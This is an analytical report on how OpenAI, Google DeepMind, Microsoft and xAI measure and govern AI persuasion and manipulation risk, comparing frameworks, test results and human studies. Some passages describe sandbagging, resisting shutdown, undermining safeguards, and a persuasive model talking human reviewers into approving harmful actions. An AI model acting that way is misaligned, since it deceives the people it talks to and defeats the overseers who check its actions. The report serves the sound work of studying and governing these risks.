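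Refusals also make scores in the payment game harder to interpret. OpenAI attributed the lower scores after mitigations mainly to models refusing to play the con artist, so the fall in o1-mini's payment rate from 14.8% to 0.7% mostly reflects refusals rather than weaker persuasion skills. The rate for o1 didn't fall, with payments in about 24% of conversations before mitigations and 27% after. The codeword game mostly avoids this problem, because asking a model to play a word game doesn't break any rules.

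The February results suggest that the two games measure different skills. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate in that comparison, and won 72% of its codeword games. Deep research, without web access, took the largest share of the money (21%) but won only 24% of its codeword games, fewer than GPT-4o. That poor result from one of OpenAI's most capable models seems inconsistent with the company's earlier suggestion that success at the codeword game correlated with general intelligence.

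GPT-4.5 got its payments by asking for very small amounts, with lines such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." It often succeeded but raised less money in total than deep research did.

The two games were the only persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 card. OpenAI called the model's results state of the art and rated its persuasion risk medium, but published no comparison with human persuaders. The 2023 definitions of medium and high persuasion risk both relied on comparisons with people, so the published evidence can't show that GPT-4.5 was medium rather than high. It was probably medium, since it was not a dramatic advance on earlier models, but that is an inference from other models' results.

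OpenAI seems to have recognised that its tests no longer measured the risk well. In the same card, it wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world, and that the influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Neither the Reddit comparison nor the games tested for these.

### Did a persuasion rating ever change a release?

The ratings never blocked a release under OpenAI's rules, because the company never rated a model higher than medium for persuasion.

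The most likely exception is deep research, which OpenAI reportedly held back from its API in February 2025 because of concerns about persuasion. The API lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. Holding deep research back would have made some sense, because developers can use an API to run a model automatically and in bulk, whereas usage limits made deep research slow to exploit inside ChatGPT.

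There is little evidence of a link to persuasion, though. In its introduction to the deep research card, OpenAI wrote that it took time before "broadening the release" to do more testing for "select risks". It didn't name persuasion there, and the new safety work it did name concerned personal information and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Even if persuasion was the reason for a delay, the medium rating didn't require one, so OpenAI would have chosen the delay as a separate precaution.

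The rating had a clearer effect on what the released models would do. In December 2024, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards for persuasion and CBRN because both had recently risen to medium. It trained o1 to refuse political persuasion tasks and did more to find and suspend people who misused its models. The released o1 also refused to write the political messages for OpenAI's own test, so the company had to report results for the version without mitigations.

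In January, OpenAI added live monitoring and targeted investigations of influence operations, extremism and political activity. Most of these measures enforce a usage policy, so OpenAI was already relying on usage policy to deal with persuasion while persuasion was still a category in its framework.

It is difficult to tell how well the refusals worked. Before releasing o3-mini, OpenAI let members of the public try to jailbreak it in a contest that covered political persuasion, illicit advice, extremism and self-harm. On average, 3.6% of attacks on o3-mini succeeded, compared with 4.0% on GPT-4o and 1.9% on o1. GPT-4.5 gave a safe response only 51% of the time on a harder set of prompts, built to defeat o3-mini in the same four areas. Neither result includes a separate figure for political persuasion.

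OpenAI also gave o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini the same ratings after mitigations as before, "to err on the side of caution". This was sensible when jailbreaks still worked, but it meant that a model that refused to write political messages could get the same persuasion rating as one that wrote them on request.

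## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion in April 2025?

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, about seven weeks after it rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and listed five criteria, but it didn't say which of them persuasion fails. The best way to reconstruct its reasoning is to apply the criteria to persuasion and then to the capabilities it kept.

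### What version 2 changed

Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable.

Self-improvement used to be part of model autonomy, the fourth category on the old scorecards. OpenAI split that category up and moved the rest of it to a new list of Research Categories. There are five:

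- Long-range Autonomy: carrying out long tasks, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring the resources to keep running
- Sandbagging: performing differently in tests than in real use, which makes the test results unreliable
- Undermining Safeguards: working against the developer's protections, for example through deception or by colluding with the models that oversee it
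- Nuclear and Radiological: helping someone to create a radiological threat, or to develop or obtain a nuclear one while escaping detection.

Persuasion is the only one of the four original categories that is on neither list, but many other risks are also missing from both. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* compares version 2 with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories, and finds that OpenAI does not prioritize testing for 21 of them.

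OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, leaving only High and Critical. It said that low and medium "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. The old deployment rule did treat low and medium models alike, but the explanation is less accurate for persuasion, since OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in December 2024 partly because persuasion had risen to medium.

No OpenAI model had rated above medium for persuasion. If OpenAI had kept the category in April 2025, its existing models would probably all have been below High, the lowest remaining threshold, and it wouldn't have had to add any safeguards immediately. Dropping the category ended OpenAI's duty to test each new model for persuasion and publish the result, and its promise to hold back any future model that reached High until adequate safeguards were in place.

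### OpenAI's explanation

In a one-paragraph explanation of the removal, OpenAI wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

The point about society is reasonable, since one developer can't stop people from producing propaganda with another developer's model, and schools, newspapers and election officials all affect how much damage propaganda does. But biological weapons and cyberattacks need a response from society too. In version 2, OpenAI promises to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches Critical biological capability, and to better policies and tools for cyberdefence if one reaches High in cybersecurity. It still tracks both capabilities. The need for a response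 from society is therefore a poor reason to stop testing models, though it does justify doing more than testing.

OpenAI named several measures that it would rely on instead:

- The Model Spec, a document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI, it prohibits using the company's products to manipulate political views, and OpenAI builds in safeguards to back this up.
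- The usage policy against political campaigning and lobbying.
- Investigations of misuse, which include finding and disrupting influence operations.
- Research on the persuasive and "relational" capabilities of models, including their effects on emotional well-being.
- Work on content provenance, meaning ways to record where a piece of content came from. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a body that develops standards for this, and supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. OpenAI (2026) still listed deepfakes and content provenance among its policy priorities in June of that year.

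OpenAI was already training its models to refuse political persuasion tasks and investigating misuse before April 2025, so the revision mainly removed the persuasion threshold and left enforcement unchanged.

The measures also fit some kinds of persuasion much better than others. A provenance label may help a voter who sees a fake video of a candidate, but it does little for someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and changes their mind anyway. Most of the measures concern politics, whereas the 2023 category also included scams, social engineering and the extraction of secrets. OpenAI didn't tie any of the measures to a level of persuasive ability at which it would have to do more.

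### Did the definition of severe harm change?

OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm is close to its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, so a higher bar does not seem to explain why persuasion no longer qualified. In 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". In 2025, it kept the dollar threshold and changed the other criterion to the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

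The 2025 framework may have narrowed the definition by replacing "severe harm" with "grave injury". Severe harm to many people could arguably include living under a government that took power by deceiving voters, while "grave injury" sounds physical. If it means only physical injury, a stolen election counts under the 2025 framework only if it leads to deaths, grave injuries or enormous economic losses. OpenAI's change log doesn't mention narrowing the definition, so OpenAI may not have intended to.

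Persuasion fit the 2023 definition awkwardly. OpenAI justified the critical level for biological and other weapons by citing millions of possible deaths. For persuasion, it cited control of nation-states and interference with democracy but gave no figure for deaths or damage. It may have considered political harm catastrophic without being able to measure it in those terms, or it may have expected political control to lead to deaths later. Either way, OpenAI believed in 2023 that persuasion belonged on a list of catastrophic risks.

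By rough estimates, persuasion alone would have to work on millions of people to meet the 2025 definition. If a fraud cost each victim $10,000, causing $200 billion of damage would take 20 million victims. If a campaign convinced people to refuse treatment during an epidemic, and one in a thousand of them died as a result, causing 5,000 deaths would require convincing five million people.

These numbers are invented, but judging by them, persuasion could cause severe harm only if it worked on the scale of a large national campaign. That would be hard to achieve, but it is roughly what OpenAI worried about in 2023, when it argued that models could make persuasion almost free.

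Much depends on whether OpenAI would add up millions of separate losses. If a terrorist releases a pathogen, the deaths all follow from one event. The victims of a fraud may have nothing in common except the software that wrote to them. OpenAI doesn't explain in version 2 how it would count such cases. (Its 2026 compliance document has a much lower bar, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but ties those figures to a single incident.)

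### The five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It credits part of this list to Meta (2025), which had published four very similar criteria two months earlier. OpenAI's main addition was "measurable".

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables severe harm. Persuasion probably meets this test, since an attacker might use a model to impersonate a manager and talk an engineer at a chemical plant into switching off a safety system. This may be unlikely, but *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI belongs to, accepts that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely to occur.

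The pathway is harder to describe for mass persuasion. A propagandist has to reach people, change their minds and get them to act, and at each stage opponents can argue back. Meta's version of the criterion also requires a threat scenario that the company can simulate. A developer could simulate the phone call to the engineer fairly easily, but not the politics of a country over several years.

A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. Persuasion meets this criterion poorly, because none of the tests OpenAI had used closely tracks the ability to change a country's politics, and the company was already reconsidering them. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher who anonymously defended the removal also mentioned that persuasion is difficult to test for before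 release.

Biological tests are also indirect, but they follow the known stages of making a weapon, whereas mass persuasion has no such stages for a test to follow. A developer can therefore learn something from a model's failures in biological tests, because a plan to make a weapon may fail if the model can't help with an essential stage.

A risk is severe if there is a plausible threat model in which the capability creates severe harm. This criterion overlaps a lot with the first, and the result for persuasion is similar. Persuasion could cause severe harm on a national scale or as one step in another attack, such as a theft of dangerous material. Someone who thinks both cases are too speculative, or that the second is really a biological or cyber risk, would conclude that persuasion fails this criterion.

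A risk is net new if nobody could produce the same outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI adds that the comparison includes the scale of the outcome, who causes it and how much it costs. Persuasion might therefore qualify, even though propaganda and fraud are ancient. In 2021, a government could pay thousands of people to argue with strangers online, but a group of five people with a small budget couldn't. With a sufficiently persuasive model, perhaps the group could achieve the same outcome.

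OpenAI applies the "net new" criterion this generously to cybersecurity. Cyberattacks aren't new either, and at the High level OpenAI worries that a model would automate existing kinds of attack and increase their volume. If greater volume makes a cyber risk net new, it should make a persuasion risk net new too.

Finally, a risk is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or if no feasible remedy can prevent it. Mass persuasion usually works slowly, and people can respond to it. Journalists can expose a campaign, platforms can remove the accounts, and voters can change their minds again. In OpenAI's voice study of GPT-4o, most of the effect on party preference had disappeared within a week.

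This doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's wording concerns the harm after the outcome occurs and sets no limit on how long preparations take. An influence campaign might last a year, but an election happens on one day and its result may stand for years. A thief who persuades an employee to hand over a model's weights has them immediately, and OpenAI can't get every copy back.

Persuasion fits the Frontier Model Forum's version of the criterion less well, because that version describes risks that typically give developers too little warning to react. An influence campaign run through a company's own service often gives warning, since the company can read what the accounts ask for and ban them. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's decision. If investigators can catch a campaign before it does severe harm, OpenAI has less need to measure the capability before release. The argument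 is weaker for a single conversation that does its damage in ten minutes, or for a model with stolen weights.

### Which criterion did persuasion fail?

The criteria "measurable" and "instantaneous or irremediable" explain the removal better than severity does. Mass persuasion plausibly fails both, and neither had a counterpart in the 2023 definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's wording suggests that severity was the reason, because the sentence rejecting persuasion also refers to "a specific definition of severe harms", with a footnote to the definition. But that definition had barely changed since 2023, when OpenAI thought persuasion belonged on the list.

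*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls some of OpenAI's grounds for excluding risks commendable, but asks for more detail on which criteria persuasion fails and why OpenAI thinks so. The right response depends on that detail. OpenAI should fund better tests if the problem is measurement, but if it considers the harm too small, better tests would help only if they showed that the harm is larger than it believed.

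A measurement problem also wouldn't explain why persuasion isn't a Research Category. OpenAI created that list for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm", and where it is already preparing for future risks. It mentions capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. That fairly describes persuasion in April 2025, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was continuing to study the subject. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, specifically objects to persuasion's omission from the list.

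OpenAI may have stopped tracking persuasion because it concluded that persuasion couldn't even contribute to severe harm, which would be a large change from 2023 and difficult to defend. Or it may have decided that usage policy and investigations were a better way to deal with persuasion, regardless of whether persuasion met the framework's criteria. The second explanation seems more likely, partly because OpenAI said in its announcement that it would handle persuasion "outside" the framework and did not call it harmless.

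The removal also brought OpenAI's framework closer to those of its competitors. OpenAI wrote that the update draws on other companies' frameworks and on feedback from bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Two months later, the Forum reported an emerging consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers much the same areas.

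The Forum adds that most countries recognise the risks in these frameworks, whereas cultural factors may affect how people see other AI risks. Nearly everyone agrees that a nerve agent is dangerous, but people disagree much more about which political messages are manipulative, and a company that sets a threshold for political persuasion may have to take a position on that. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason, but it would have been a sensible one.

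### Self-improvement and nuclear weapons

OpenAI explained its decisions on self-improvement and nuclear risk more fully than its decision on persuasion, so they show how strictly it applied the criteria. The table compares all three. The entries are judgements based on OpenAI's published reasons, and OpenAI has not published its own comparison.

| Criterion | Persuasion | AI self-improvement | Nuclear weapons |
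|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably, more clearly for one target than for a whole country | Yes, according to OpenAI | Uncertain, because of the physical barriers |
| Measurable | Poorly | Fairly well, through the speed of research | Not fully outside a classified setting |
| Severe | Only on a very large scale or as a step in another attack | Only through what faster progress leads to | Clearly |
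| Net new | Yes, if cost and scale count | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, if a model enabled a group that could not otherwise build one |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on the outcome | Potentially irremediable, according to OpenAI | Clearly |
| Place in version 2 | Neither list | Tracked Category | Research Category |

OpenAI made self-improvement a Tracked Category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe, "hard-to-predict" consequences, but it didn't describe a specific way in which thousands of people would die. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That would not injure anyone by itself, but OpenAI is concerned that research might then speed up until new dangers appear faster than the company can identify and control them.

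That is a reasonable concern, but the path to severe harm is indirect. OpenAI seems to have accepted an open-ended argument about severity for self-improvement but not for persuasion. A model that can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests could also have severe consequences that are hard to predict.

Self-improvement is easier to measure, though. OpenAI can observe how quickly its own researchers work, but it has no comparable way to observe a model's effect on a country's voters. One sign of Critical capability is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI could check this against its own records.

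By contrast, the harm from nuclear weapons is plainly severe, but OpenAI pointed out that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. So it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories, promised to consult US national security officials, and continued to test whether its models refuse dangerous requests about building weapons.

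OpenAI explained the obstacles, kept the risk on a list and said what it would do next, as one would expect for a serious risk that it can't measure properly. Persuasion is also hard to measure, but OpenAI gave a shorter explanation for it and left it off the list. The criteria can justify this difference only if OpenAI considered persuasion much less severe, and it published no analysis of how severe persuasion might be.

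### What remains of the old category

Persuasion hasn't entirely gone from version 2. Some of the abilities that OpenAI grouped under it in 2023 now appear inside other categories.

| Part of the 2023 category | Where OpenAI deals with it after April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Political articles, messages and chatbots | Model Spec, usage policy and misuse investigations |
| Social engineering by a model acting without human direction | Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category |
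| Deception aimed at the model's own overseers | Undermining Safeguards, a Research Category |
| Phishing by a person who uses a model | Probably cybersecurity, if a model automates the whole attack, and otherwise usage policy |
| Scams that involve no hacking | Usage policy and misuse investigations |

Long-range Autonomy covers social engineering only when a model uses it, without human direction, as a step in a larger threat. The category wouldn't apply if a criminal asked a model to write a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password, because a person would be directing the model.

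OpenAI's requirements for Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards also take effect only if a model has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, meaning biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. For Long-range Autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. For Undermining Safeguards, it requires that the case for its protections hold up against any ability it has found in the model to undermine them. A model that was extremely good at deceiving people but mediocre at everything else would trigger neither requirement.

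Such a lopsided model may never exist, since the same training tends to improve many skills together. The more realistic problem is a persuasive model that also crosses another threshold. Several safeguards that OpenAI suggests for misaligned models rely on people to approve an agent's actions, read its reasoning or respond to alarms from a monitoring system. A persuasive model might convince these reviewers that a harmful action is routine. OpenAI partly anticipates this by suggesting studies of whether reviewers reliably understand alarms and act on them in time. A separate measure of persuasion would help OpenAI judge how far to trust those reviewers, but version 2 doesn't require one.

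OpenAI promises to review the latest findings on each Research Category periodically and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can then recommend changes. Persuasion is not on the list of Research Categories, so it gets no such review of its own. It could still return through OpenAI's broader risk assessments or through the review of the whole framework that it promises at least once a year.

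Persuasion does not seem to be a priority in the revision that OpenAI was working on in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote that the changes would bring together its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment, and did not mention persuasion.

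## How do other developers treat persuasion beside cyber and biology?

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for it under the name "harmful manipulation". Microsoft and xAI have since also named manipulation as a risk, but neither has said what level of this capability would make a model too dangerous to release.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

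Google DeepMind groups manipulation with cyber and CBRN threats as a misuse risk. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for manipulation if, when people interact with it, it can manipulate them well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings, and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

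Google DeepMind's category is narrower than OpenAI's 2023 category, since it seems to exclude a model that only writes propaganda for a person to post. It also requires the model to change both beliefs and behaviour. But Google DeepMind doesn't say how large a "substantial" change is, and its framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts.

The cyber and CBRN levels are defined by how much uplift a model gives an attacker, whereas the manipulation level depends on what the model can do to the person it is talking to. Manipulation still involves an attacker, such as a fraudster who sets up a chatbot as a financial adviser, but the model does the manipulating.

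Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level "exploratory", describes the research behind it as "nascent", and warns that the level may change substantially. It still attaches rules to that level for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, so a model that reached it would need a safety case before general external release, as would a model that reached the cyber level. In the same version, the company also calls its misalignment levels exploratory, and for that reason attaches no such rules to them.

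### The same safeguards for different reasons

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each CCL, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a developer protects its model weights. It recommends the same level for all three misuse risks.

| | CBRN | Cyber | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does at the CCL | Gives uplift to people with low to medium resources in set scenarios | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts |
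| Security level, September 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Security level, April 2026 | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ |
| Reason for protecting the weights | Defences against some threats are hard to build | Well-resourced states might want the model | None given beyond the general risk of theft |
| Reason for not going higher | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the damage | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
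| Lower tier for less severe harm | Yes, since April 2026 | No | No |

The argument about slower harm resembles one of the better reasons for OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion, that people often have time to respond to an influence campaign. Google DeepMind drew a more limited conclusion from it, deciding against very expensive security but keeping the threshold.

The deployment process is also the same for all three risks. Staff develop safeguards against the specific capability, such as extra training, monitoring, account moderation or identity checks. They test whether people can get around them, and an internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

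Google DeepMind makes an allowance for similar models already on the market, which could weaken its manipulation threshold in practice. Most large developers have thresholds for biological and cyber risks, so a competitor's dangerous model would probably have some protections against those risks. Few have a threshold for manipulation. If several companies released highly manipulative models without special safeguards, Google DeepMind could argue that one more would make little difference.

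Google DeepMind left the wording of the manipulation level unchanged in version 3.1 (April 2026). The main change for manipulation was the move to Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

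The new lower tier covers "significant but not severe" harm. It applies to CBRN threats and to a model's ability to evade human oversight, but not to persuasion. If a model could reliably talk people out of their savings, and the total damage would be significant but not severe, the framework would not require Google DeepMind to act, although its other safety policies might. The company says it may add lower tiers for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

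*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes both changes. It criticises the company for not saying who can block a release or when it would involve outside experts, and suggests that the company could better justify its choice of thresholds. These points matter more for manipulation than for biology, because manipulation has fewer established tests that outsiders can use to check the company's judgement.

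### How Gemini 3 Pro scored

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for all three misuse risks. The model reached none of the critical capability levels (CCLs), but it did reach the alert threshold for cyber.

| Domain | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, but usually without enough new or detailed information to help an attacker much | Not reached | Not reached |
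| Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More effective than non-AI material on most measures, but not significantly better than earlier models | Not reached | Not reached |

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the threshold in cyber, and its manipulation results "did not near alert thresholds". OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o showed almost the reverse, with persuasion as the only medium risk. Part of the difference must come from models' progress in hacking between 2024 and 2025, but the two companies also set different thresholds. OpenAI's medium level began at about the persuasiveness of ordinary human writing, while Google DeepMind's critical capability level begins at severe harm.

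The manipulation result came from a study of 610 people whom Google DeepMind recruited in the UK through Prolific, an online platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google DeepMind measured all participants' opinions before and after, and asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

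Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study found no significant difference in how well the two models changed people's minds. This does not show that they were equally effective. If every participant had a 50% chance of changing their mind, random variation alone could produce a gap of eight or nine percentage points between groups of 421 and 189 people. Comparisons of only some participants would be even less precise.

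Google DeepMind also didn't publish in the report how large an effect would have triggered an alert. For cyber, it explained in more detail how tests relate to harm. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, split each one into phases, and asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase and how much of it AI could automate. It can then use a test score to estimate how much money a model would save an attacker.

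For manipulation, Google DeepMind started from a list of possible harms and focused on the high-risk areas its experts considered least unlikely. It gave no similar calculation of how a change in opinion would lead to severe harm. The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical capability level is still plausible, because the model did not clearly improve on its predecessor, but outsiders can't tell how far below it was.

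The results also led to different safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would continue to apply mitigations for cyber, where the model had reached the alert threshold, and for CBRN as a precaution. For manipulation, it promised to monitor the model's behaviour, improve its tests and "explore additional mitigations". *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports a similar answer from when the company introduced the manipulation threshold. A representative asked about limiting the danger said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations.

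The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still closest to the CCL for cyber. Google reported that it had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents.

### The study of 10,101 people

Google DeepMind's researchers later tested Gemini 3 Pro on many more people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments, one on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. There were 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

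Each person first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the three groups then talked to a model with a hidden goal. In the "explicit steering" group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

The conversations lasted at least five turns each way. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a small bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. At the end, the researchers told participants that the charities,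 funds and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone moved further in the direction they already leaned, and as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. The table shows where the AI groups differed significantly from the people who read cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | More common in both AI groups | More common in both, especially with explicit steering | Less common with non-explicit steering |
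| Flipped belief | More common in both AI groups | More common in both AI groups | More common with explicit steering |
| Petition or request for advice | More common in both AI groups | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Commitment of money | No significant difference | More common in both AI groups | No significant difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics may have made it duller to talk to. Participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health experiments, which made them harder to beat.

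In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US. In the policy experiments, for example, people in India were more likely to sign a petition or commit money, even though the experiments strengthened their beliefs less often.

This is a problem for the earlier decision on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind had based its efficacy result on UK participants and measured it through petitions and donations, as in the later policy experiments. The larger study suggests that such results don't transfer reliably to finance or to India. Gemini 3 Pro may still have been below the threshold, but a study of one country and one type of topic was not enough to establish how manipulative the model could be in other countries or on other topics.

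### More manipulation did not mean more success

The researchers also counted how often the model tried to manipulate people in the policy experiments. They used another language model to look for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an outside group. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering.

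Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds about policy. The version that used manipulative techniques more than three times as often did not do significantly better on any of the policy outcomes. In finance, explicit steering strengthened beliefs more often but made no significant difference to flipped beliefs or investments.

Some techniques may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it attacked an outside group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because the other person is already resisting.

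The findings make the manipulation CCL harder to apply. A developer can't estimate how effective a model is by counting its manipulative replies, so it needs slow and expensive studies with people. If a model told not to deceive is about as effective as one told to manipulate, much of the effect may come from ordinary persuasion. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns "manipulative capabilities", but its main test can't separate them from the ability to argue well.

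The study has other limits as evidence about severe harm. Each participant had one text conversation, with little at stake, and the study compared these conversations with written cards rather than with a skilled human persuader. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't test using models to write campaign material. King writes that the company plans to study audio, video, images and models that can take actions, and is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held beliefs.

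### Microsoft

Microsoft has tracked harmful manipulation under its *Frontier Governance Framework* since February 2026 but has no levels for it. It defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability "to strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". Unlike Google DeepMind's definition, this could cover mass propaganda as well as conversations.

Microsoft describes low, medium, high and critical risk levels for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It may release a model rated low or medium with its usual safeguards, but a high or critical rating requires further review and mitigations. For manipulation, it says only that it is researching how to evaluate models and how to decide what risk is acceptable. It says almost the same about loss of control, which it added at the same time as manipulation.

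Microsoft also tests models in two stages, and a persuasive model might not reach the second. The first stage uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, software engineering and tool use, none of which is a social ability. Microsoft tests for dangerous capabilities only if a model does well on these benchmarks. This may not matter much if the most persuasive models are also the best at reasoning, but OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was good at persuasion and poor at hacking, which suggests that a model's skills can be uneven.

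Microsoft assigns a level to some persuasion risk because it includes social engineering under cyber. It rates a model as a medium cyber risk if the model helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing by automating some of the planning. Microsoft could therefore release such a model without extra review.

Microsoft relies on usage policy for the rest, arguing that persuasion risks often come from how someone deploys a model. It forbids customers to use its AI services to intentionally misinform people or manipulate their behaviour. OpenAI gave usage policy a similar role in 2025, but Microsoft kept manipulation on its list while it looks for a way to measure the risk. OpenAI could have done roughly the same by making persuasion a Research Category.

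### xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to organise its framework around two broad risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) called them malicious use and loss of control. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has four primary risk domains: CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) credits the term to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but its definition matches Google DeepMind's description of the domain word for word. xAI then gives each of the other three domains a section on the danger and its response, and gives manipulation none. It promises to judge every risk against acceptance criteria, but it doesn't say what result would make a model too manipulative.

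The company had already tested for manipulation by then. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports on dual-use capabilities in biology, chemistry, cyber and manipulation. xAI used six benchmarks for biology and chemistry, two for cyber and one for manipulation. These are some of the results, all before safeguards:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55% | 54% | 22% |
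| Interpreting figures from biology papers | 29% | 66% | 77% |
| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | 43% | 53% | None given |
| Codeword game (MakeMeSay) | 13% | 8% | None given |

The manipulation test is the codeword game from OpenAI's system cards. xAI used a version of its Grok 3 Mini as the victim and gave the manipulator 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won only 8% of its games. Because the game is "particularly simple", xAI concluded from this result that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

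The test doesn't support that conclusion. xAI is worried about models that are superhuman at changing people's beliefs and could support large disinformation campaigns, but the codeword game doesn't involve people or beliefs. Deep research scored poorly on the game despite being good at many other things, so a model that does badly on it might still be good at writing persuasive articles.

A low persuasion score would be more informative if xAI had also shown that it tried hard to get a high one. Grok 4.20 scored lower than Grok 4 on the persuasion test while improving at hacking and on most of the biology tests. It may be less manipulative, or it may have refused to take part, broken the rules by saying the codeword, or faced a victim that was good at guessing. xAI doesn't report how many losses had each cause.

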